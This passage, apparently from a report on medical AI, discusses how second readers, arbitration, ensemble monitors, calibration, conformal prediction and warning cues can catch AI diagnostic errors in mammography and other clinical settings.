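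A second reader does not catch an error that the first reader also makes. Another 911 women had an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Both radiologists had scored 735 of these women (81%) as normal, so their cases never reached a consensus discussion. Many of the cancers were probably not visible yet. In earlier reviews that Martiniussen and colleagues cite, radiologists who knew about the cancer could see it on 20% to 25% of the previous mammograms.

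### When both readers miss the same patient

Two readers protect patients well only if they tend to miss different ones. Among patients who have the disease, the share that both readers miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each reader misses when reading alone, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one reader makes a miss by the other no more likely, and it rises as they miss more of the same patients. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from cases that both find hard.

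Suppose an AI misses 10% of 1,000 ill patients and a radiologist misses 15%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 15 patients. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 47. The radiologist still misses 15% overall, but she catches only 53 of the AI's 100 misses instead of 85. At a correlation of 0.79, the highest possible with these miss rates, she catches none of them.

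A less accurate second reader can therefore be the better safeguard. If the radiologist missed 20% of the ill patients but her misses were independent of the AI's, both would miss only 2.0%. If she missed just 10% but her misses had a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's, both would miss 3.7%.

Two readers' agreement rate is a poor measure of how correlated their misses are. Nearly everyone screened is healthy, so the readers will agree on most cases even if their misses are unrelated. To estimate the correlation, a hospital needs a group of patients known to have the disease and a count of how many both readers missed.

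Radiologists and AI may make some of the same errors, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect and the AI learned from labels that radiologists helped to produce. But there is evidence that an AI second reader can catch cancers that a second human misses. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, 723 of whom had cancer diagnosed at that screening or in the following 39 months. At least one of the two original readers had flagged 55.7% of those 723 women. When Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader, the figure rose to 65.4%. Part of the increase came from flagging more women in general, since the pair with the AI cleared 88.2% of healthy women, while the two human readers cleared 91.3%.

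### Where the AI can take part

The AI's place in the process determines who is in a position to notice its errors.

| What the AI does | Who can catch a cancer it misses | Who can catch its false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one of two readers | The remaining reader | The arbitrators |
| Sorts cases into single or double reading | The single reader | The two readers |
| Marks findings on the image | A reader who also searches the unmarked areas | The reader who inspects the mark |
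| Raises an alert after a reader calls a case normal | The readers, who look before any alert appears | The reader who gets the alert |
| Adds a third reading to two human ones | The two human readers | The arbitrators |

Using AI to replace a reader or sort cases saves work by removing a human reading, which leaves one person instead of two to catch the AI's misses. Using it as a third reader keeps both human readings but creates more cases to settle. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* and found that it could detect additional cancers. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results during their own readings but had them at the consensus meeting. The AI could therefore influence the final decision but not the initial human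 readings.

### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings to help them with detection. The control group had standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomised in 2021 and 2022.

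| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with a rate 18% higher and don't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.70.

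The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. At the detection rates given earlier, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78% if the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups. Some of those extra cancers might otherwise have appeared only years later or never caused harm, so the interval cancer rate is the better measure of dangerous misses.

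The trial is good evidence that AI and radiologists, working in this arrangement, can read mammograms about as safely as two radiologists, and with less work. As with the trial's earlier results, though, the totals don't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors. An interval cancer in the AI group counts the same whether the AI rated it as low risk and a single radiologist also missed it, or the AI marked it and the radiologists dismissed it. The total would also be the same whether the AI missed 10% of cancers and the radiologists caught half of those, or the AI missed 5% and the radiologists caught none.

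### An alert after a normal reading

The German PRAIM study recorded what happened when a radiologist and the AI disagreed. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI product called Vara MG.

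The software tagged examinations that looked clearly normal. It showed nothing for those that looked highly suspicious unless the radiologist called one normal. An alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
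| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was then recalled | 541 |
| She had cancer | 204 |

About one in 11 alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield for an automatic warning. The radiologist had already read the mammogram without marks, so the alert couldn't bias her first reading, and it gave her a specific spot to inspect.

Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women, as often happened in Norway. Still, 204 cancers in 260,739 women is 0.8 per 1,000, close to the study's estimated overall gain from AI of 1.0 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7), based on detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells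 confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have become dangerous.

The estimate of the overall gain depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, so the AI group contained easier cases. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

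Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. When the study came out, nobody knew how many of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM also has some rare data on clinicians catching cancers that the AI missed in routine care. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. In the control group, which they read without the AI software, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classified as normal. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI gave no verdict. But the radiologists also chose which examinations to read with AI, and with so few cancers the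 difference could be due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may put automation bias to good use by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias would make them less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI had missed.

### How often arbitration overrules the correct reader

A second reader's correct finding helps the patient only if arbitration upholds it. In the Norwegian records, 97 women with interval cancer and 243 with cancer found at the next screening had an earlier mammogram that one radiologist had flagged and the consensus discussion had dismissed. If all those cancers were visible at the time, consensus overruled the correct reader in about a third of the cancers on which the readers had disagreed (340 of 1,037). The real share is probably lower, because some of the tumours will have developed later or in a different place from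 the one the radiologist flagged.

Disagreement between the radiologists was associated with a higher rate of interval cancer even after they had settled it. About 3.9 per 1,000 women dismissed at consensus had an interval cancer, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that the women dismissed at consensus might benefit from personalised follow-up.

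Settling disagreements can be worth the effort. Robinson and Johnston, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), report on 815 women at one British screening unit whose readers had disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disagreements.

Warren and colleagues tested what happens when one of the disagreeing readers is an AI. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases under the two protocols common in the NHS. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The arbitrators could see which opinion came from the AI.

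| | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | Human and AI, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening, flagged | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers, flagged | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, flagged | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, a human and the AI had flagged more than twice as many of the cancers found later as two humans had. Arbitration removed nearly all of this advantage. Arbitrators dismissed about three-quarters of those flags in the AI group and about three-fifths in the human group. Any early suspicion therefore risks being overruled, and the risk is higher when AI is involved.

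The arbitrators were usually right when they overruled the AI's recalls, so prejudice alone doesn't explain their decisions. They correctly overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it had recalled a woman without cancer, and 93% of all the cases they saw involved no cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the tumour's location in 84 of these. In 36, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the arbitrators were right to reject the marks. In 24, it had marked only the tumour. The other 24 had both right and wrong marks, or a second tumour that the AI had missed.

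Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could use for comparison but the AI did not analyse. An area that hasn't changed for years is less worrying, which may have led them to dismiss some real cancers. The AI also showed no score for how suspicious it rated each mark. Even if the arbitrators had agreed with the AI, further tests on such early tumours might have found nothing.

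These results suggest that simulated trials can overstate the benefit of AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI, reported a 17.7% increase in cancer detection when the AI replaced the second reader in a simulation. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found only 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies used different samples, but the simulated gain also depends on an assumption about how arbitrators will treat the AI's findings.

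Arbitration also takes up some of the time the AI saves. Human readings fell by 46% after allowing for examinations the AI couldn't process, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

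The ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women found a similar reluctance to act on AI findings. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that radiologists in consensus discussions recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the radiologist-only group and 22% in the AI-only group had cancer. The radiologists may have chosen the most convincing AI findings, which would raise the 22% figure. However, the recall and cancer rates together give about five cancers per 1,000 radiologist-only flags and ten per 1,000 AI-only flags, so the AI's findings led to more diagnoses per flag even though the radiologists acted on a smaller share of them.

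### Whether an AI's disagreement should bring in another doctor

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a rule for diagnosis in general that resembles NHS arbitration. The doctor makes a diagnosis, and then the AI gives its own. The doctor may proceed if the two agree, but must get a second opinion from another doctor if the AI contradicts her.

Kempt and Nagel note that when two doctors disagree, each has reason to become less confident, and they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise they need more evidence. An opaque AI can't do this. A doctor who rejects its diagnosis can't identify where it went wrong, and one who adopts it can justify the change only by the AI's record. The AI also can't take responsibility if the patient comes to harm. Kempt and Nagel compare it to a respected colleague who disagrees with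 the doctor but dies before explaining why. They think the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was.

The main objection concerns cases in which the doctor and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because the two may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. If they are right, a second doctor would have to review every case, and the AI would save no time. Doctors may be tempted to skip this justification. In interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would trust or rely on the AI if it confirmed their own view.

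Jongsma and Sand are right that a doctor and the software can agree on a wrong answer, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs another doctor. In the earlier constructed example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist and the software agreed on 65 and were right on 60 of those, or 92%, so a hospital that can arrange only a few extra readings should use them on the 35 where the two disagreed. The five shared errors would still get through, and there would be more of them if the two tended to make the same mistakes. The Validation and Explanation Views differ on whether a measured 92% is enough to justify relying on agreement.

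The rule also assumes that the doctor reached her diagnosis independently. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor could look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. Their remedies are an appeal to professional ethics and software that gives its diagnosis only after the doctor has given hers. The software is safer, for the same reasons that apply to recording a first judgement.

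Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that finding a second doctor could cause a dangerous delay, and that the second doctor might propose a third answer or share the first doctor's biases. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that such reviews also use a lot of resources.

The second doctor also may not make decisions more accurate. Suppose another radiologist settles the 35 disputed X-rays and is right on 70% of them, whether the software or the first radiologist was right. She would catch seven of the ten errors the software made on them, while the first radiologist, deciding alone, caught only three. But she would also reject seven or eight of the software's 25 correct answers, so she would be right about as often as the software. Kempt and Nagel care mainly about who can justify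 the decision and answer for it, so this wouldn't refute them. A hospital that adopts the rule to improve accuracy should check whether its second doctors are better than the AI at the disputed cases.

In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, about 53% of doctors said they would request a third opinion if they disagreed with an AI as accurate as physicians. If the AI were more accurate than physicians, about 68% would request one, and about 11% would simply favour the AI.

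### Second opinions on treatment plans

Later tests can often settle a disagreement about a mammogram, but they may not settle one about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lungs and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imagined AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers no drugs and close monitoring. Clinical guidelines don't settle the question, and the doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. The disagreement hasn't exposed an error in either plan, but it may still be useful if it makes the doctor weigh the risk of bleeding more carefully.

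The benefit of a second opinion also depends on when the doctor gets one. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some experienced clinicians described consulting AI only when still unsure whether a patient had melanoma. This saves time but leaves out the cases in which they are confident but wrong.

Software that reviews plans automatically can reach those cases, but it can also interrupt too often. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes several versions tried by Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. The first used decision trees built into the patient record to give reminders about some common conditions, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of problems clinicians saw each day. Penda then introduced an early assistant based on a large language model and noticed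 some improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback.

These improvements were qualitative, so they don't show how many bad plans the feedback corrected or how many good ones it made worse. Still, they gave Penda enough confidence to develop a further version, AI Consult. It was meant to step in at key decision points without causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many warnings that they stop paying attention. Penda also had to work with clinicians to increase their use of the tool.

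A second opinion can make a plan worse as well as better, as GPT-4's analysis did for some physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues. To judge whether software like AI Consult works as a safeguard, a clinic would have to count both the plans that improved and the plans that got worse, using reviewers who don't know which plan came first.

### One model checking another

A hospital could also have a second AI model check the first, which would be far cheaper than employing another doctor. The joint-miss formula applies here too. If each of two models misses 10% of ill patients and their misses are unrelated, 1% get past both. That rises to 6.4% if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Running the same model twice may catch an occasional random error, but if the model makes the same errors every time, the correlation is 1 and the second run catches nothing.

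Models from different companies may share errors if they learned from the same material. If an outdated dose appears throughout the medical texts used to train two language models, both may recommend it. Two image models could miss the same kind of tumour because few examples of it were available to either company. A doctor could not tell from the answers that the models agreed because of a shared gap in their training.

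A second model that checks the first should see only the original case. If shown the first model's answer, it might copy it, as GPT-4 seems to have done with physicians' diagnoses. Developers also use disagreement between models as an automatic warning, but this fails when all the models make the same error.

Before relying on two models as a pair, a hospital can test whether they miss the same patients. Suppose both models review 200 past patients known to have a disease, and each misses 20. If they have two missed patients in common, the misses look unrelated. If they have 12 in common, the correlation is about 0.56, and the second model has caught only eight of the 20 patients the first one missed.

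## Automatic warnings that a single output may be wrong

A hospital can't arrange a second read for every AI recommendation, but software could warn the clinician, when she sees an output, that it is more likely than usual to be wrong. These warnings can come from checking the input data, from the system's own confidence, or from comparing its output with those of other models. None of these methods requires anyone to follow the system's reasoning.

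### Checks on the input

Before running the model, software can reject a blurred image or one of the wrong body part, prompt the user for a missing blood result, and refuse to run the model on a ten-year-old if the developers tested it only on adults. How many errors these checks catch depends on what they compare the data with. If somebody enters a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, a rule that rejects weights above 300 kilograms will miss the error, but a comparison with last month's weight of 68 kilograms will catch it.

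Missing data can be harder to notice, because some software fills the gap with a typical value. If nobody has measured a patient's lactate, the software may calculate her sepsis risk as though the result were normal. The clinician sees a reassuring score and no sign that an important test is missing, unless the software lists the values it filled in.

Rules can't cover every way a patient may differ from those the model learned from. Developers can also compare the numerical pattern that a network extracts from a new image with the patterns from its training images, and issue a warning if none are similar. Because this method detects unusual images rather than errors, it can flag an image that the model reads correctly and fail to flag an ordinary-looking one in which the model misses a tumour.

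A model's performance can also depend on the device that took the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a test by Assaad and colleagues of a model that reads slides of thyroid cells. On the same 100 slides, its AUROC was 0.978 with images from a scanner and 0.895 with images from a smartphone. Varying the colours of the training images raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. Until developers make such a correction, software could refuse smartphone images.

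An image can also pass every reasonable quality check and still lead to a wrong answer. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 medical students and doctors scanned the same five patients, who each had a thyroid lump. Each operator froze the frame that showed the lump best, and Samsung's S-Detect software labelled the lump possibly benign or possibly malignant. The software's accuracy averaged 71.3% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

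The experienced operators scored much higher for scanning skill than the students, but the software was no more accurate on their frames (72.2% correct, against 74.4% for the students). With only five patients, chance could also explain the full range of accuracy across operators. If every operator had been equally likely to produce a frame that the software read correctly, one or two of the 20 would still have reached 100%, and about one would have scored 40%. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that the choice of frame matters than that some operators reliably choose better frames.

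The results for individual patients are more worrying. The software correctly classified two benign lumps in every scan and a third benign lump in 90% of scans, but the fourth in only 55%. It correctly classified the one cancer in only 15%. In 11 cases, operators changed their biopsy recommendation after seeing the software's answer, and seven of those changes were from right to wrong.

The software could read several frames and warn the operator if its answers differ. Suppose it read three frames of each lump, and each frame had the same chance of a correct answer as in the experiment. The answers would conflict about 74% of the time for the fourth benign lump, but only 38% of the time for the cancer. The software would call the cancer benign on all three frames 61% of the time, without triggering a warning. Frames from one operator would probably resemble one another more than frames from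 20 people, so conflicts would be even rarer in practice.

### Calibration and abstention

Many systems attach a probability to their output, and a low probability could serve as a warning. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, give the usual definition of calibration: among outputs with confidence p, a share p should be correct. A calibrated system that is 90% confident on each of 100 scans should be right on about 90 of them. They note that modern neural networks are often overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their confidence implies.

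The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group outputs into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the outputs. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on 60 scans and is right on 45 (75%), and reports 60% confidence on another 40 and is right on 24 (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

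Good calibration alone doesn't help anyone find errors. A system that is right on 80% of scans could attach 80% confidence to every scan and be perfectly calibrated, but its errors would have the same confidence as its correct answers. Confidence is a useful warning only if it is lower on the errors. Developers often correct overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities after training. With a yes-or-no output, this usually doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so an error that ranked among the most confident answers stays there.

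If confidence does separate errors from correct answers, developers can use it for abstention, in which the system leaves cases it is likely to get wrong to a clinician. They choose a minimum confidence, and the system gives no output on any case below it. In a hypothetical example, a system reads 1,000 scans and would get 100 of them wrong.

| Minimum confidence | Scans answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Scans passed to a clinician |
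|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of scans answered shows how much human work each reduction in errors requires. If the software's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate would stay at 10% however many scans it passed to a person. Here the rate falls, but ten errors remain even when the software answers only the half of the scans it is most confident about.

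The plot also leaves out clinicians' errors on the cases the software passes to them, which tend to be hard for people too. If the clinician misreads 50 of the 200 scans below the 80% threshold, the total is 90 errors, barely fewer than the 100 the system would have made alone.

Using the same confidence threshold for positive and negative results works badly in screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 10 of the 9,415 people the software did not flag had the disease, so "nothing found" was right about 99.9% of the time. Even a well-calibrated system could report more than 99% confidence on most of its misses. Developers can set a much stricter threshold for negative results, such as referring anyone whose estimated chance of disease exceeds 0.5%, but this sends many more healthy people to a clinician.

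### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer with a probability. The developers choose how often the list should contain the true diagnosis, for example 80% of the time, and use past cases to work out how long the lists must be.

1. Collect past cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the system. This is the calibration set. A real one should contain hundreds of cases, but nine are enough to show the arithmetic.
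2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the system thought the truth unlikely. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by the chosen rate and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.60.
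4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Empty |

The software could show patient A's diagnosis as usual and warn the doctor about patients B and C.

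The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine past ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of falling within the cut-off. This is true even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor system will need longer lists to achieve it.

The guarantee holds on average across all cases, but may not hold for a particular patient or group. Suppose 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and their lists contain the correct diagnosis 85% of the time, while the other 10% have lists that contain it 35% of the time. The average is still 80%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to short lists, so a doctor can't assume that a list with one diagnosis is right 80% of the time. Developers can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but only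 for groups they have identified and have enough past cases from.

The guarantee fails when new patients differ from the calibration set. If the hospital buys a different scanner and the system starts giving the true diagnosis lower probabilities, the old cut-off of 0.60 will leave that diagnosis off the list more often, even though the lists may look no different.

### Deferring to a clinician

Abstaining based on a confidence threshold ignores how good the clinician is. The clinician may be less accurate than the software on a case where its confidence is low, or more accurate on one where its confidence is high. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, was an early attempt to account for both the software's confidence and the clinician's accuracy. It used past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis to learn at which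 confidence levels the AI had been more reliable than the clinicians. At other levels, it deferred to the clinicians. It did not need access to the AI's internal workings.

On past mammograms from Britain, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration while missing the same share of cancers, and it would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

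Google DeepMind described these medical settings as hypothetical. The researchers used decisions clinicians had already made, so they couldn't observe how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC deferred. CoDoC also uses the AI's average accuracy at each confidence level to decide whether to rely on it. If the AI is usually right at 98% confidence, CoDoC will accept its outputs at that level, including the few that are wrong.

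### Checking a commercial product against other models

Many commercial products return only a yes or no. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a way to estimate how reliable each answer is. They trained five networks at Stanford to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. These networks, together called the Ensembled Monitoring Model, analyze each scan alongside the commercial product, and the share that agree with the product indicates how far to trust its result.

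They tested this on 2,919 scans with a product that the FDA had cleared.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on about 9% of scans when all five networks agreed with it, and on 35% when at least one disagreed. If a hospital had rechecked every scan with any disagreement, it would have reviewed 45% of the scans, including 77% of those the product got wrong.

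The other 138 errors raised no warning. They were a small percentage of cases, as Fang and colleagues say, but they made up 23% of the product's errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or harmless features that closely resembled a bleed. The networks agreed more on larger bleeds, so their agreement was strongest where the product least needed checking. This problem of shared errors also affects second readers.

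The counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the sample but raised only 60 false alarms. In 117 of the 532 misses, all five networks also found no bleed. At least one network detected a bleed in the other 415, but not all of these cases would have led to a warning. To limit false alarms, Fang and colleagues advised lower confidence in a negative result only if all five networks contradicted it, so the radiologist would get no warning if four detected a bleed and one did not. For positive results, contradiction by three networks was enough.

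How well the warnings worked depended on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the positive results that carried a warning raised the accuracy of positive results by a relative 38%, and only 0.14% of results were reviewed unnecessarily. For negative results, the gain was 0.41%, and 1.4% were reviewed unnecessarily. The method was therefore best at catching false alarms, which are already easier to catch.

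Fang and colleagues consider the trade-off for negative results unfavourable when bleeding is that rare. But many hospitals would probably accept it if it meant about three unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed found, since a missed brain bleed can kill. A more serious weakness is the assumption that radiologists always reach the right answer after a warning. Arbitrators in breast screening often dismissed correct findings, so the real gains would be smaller.

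A hospital would also need thousands of labelled scans to build such a monitor for each product. The benefit of more training data levelled off at around 10,000 scans, and four or five networks were enough. Agreement rates could also help reveal drift later.

### Uncertainty in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, but that probability depends partly on the wording. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, and its probability is split between them, so each phrase can look uncertain even if the model would almost always give that diagnosis.

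Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model generates text, and measures how much the answers differ. Tahermazandarani and colleagues mention one method that places the answers in a numerical space where similar meanings lie close together, and another that uses disagreement among the answers directly.

A measure called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning. A second model can do this by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. The software then calculates

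H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose ten answers to the case of a breathless patient use eight different wordings, but six mean a blood clot in the lungs, three mean heart failure and one means pneumonia. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same diagnosis and 3.3 if all ten meant different ones. The software could warn the doctor whenever the entropy exceeded a value chosen on past cases.

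This method detects answers that vary, as invented details often do. It can't detect a mistake the model makes every time, because the entropy is then 0. High entropy doesn't always mean an error either, because a case may have several reasonable next steps. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and a long consultation note contains many statements that the software would have to check separately.

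*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews measurements in medicine and concludes that neither a model's stated confidence nor its internal probabilities reveal much about whether an answer is right. Part of the cause may be training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which raises accuracy but also inflates confidence.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models, including GPT-5. In one test, they added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete or ambiguous. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. It was the only model with fairly good calibration. However, the questions still contained all their original information, so a model may have been right to ignore the warnings, which makes them a weak test of caution.

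In a harder test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." Some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence, and the models differed widely in how often they abstained. This test more closely resembles a dangerous error in practice, where the correct diagnosis may not be among those under consideration. But the substitute option was not quite true, because the question could still contain enough information to identify the disease, so a model had some reason to reject it.

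Tests outside medicine suggest that some models are better calibrated than others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, though newer models weren't always better. Two models did better than the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A warning system based on such confidence would raise needless doubts about easy cases and too few about hard ones.

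A hospital therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy or release date whether its stated confidence is useful. The hospital would have to test the model on cases like its own and check whether the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Even GPT-5's good average calibration on the exam questions doesn't establish that its confidence would be lower when it is wrong on those cases.

### A trial of coloured warnings

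Warnings only help if clinicians respond to them sensibly. The group in Lahore whose earlier trial found that wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

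The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first, an accuracy anchor, gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and was meant to give physicians a realistic expectation. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour.

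| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | At or above its usual accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 80% and 70% would average about 82% and produce a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average about 87% and produce an orange light, even though one model's rating was far below 85%.

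Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to large.

The figure appears to be an average over all six cases, so it combines the effect on wrong advice with the effect on correct advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, the gain on the three cases with errors would be about 15 points. If they also made physicians reject some correct advice, the gain on wrong advice would be larger. But a green or orange light may instead have encouraged physicians to accept correct advice, in which case the gain on wrong advice would be less than 15 points.

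The trial also can't separate the effect of the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes from the effect of the case-specific warning. The reminder alone might have produced much of the gain.

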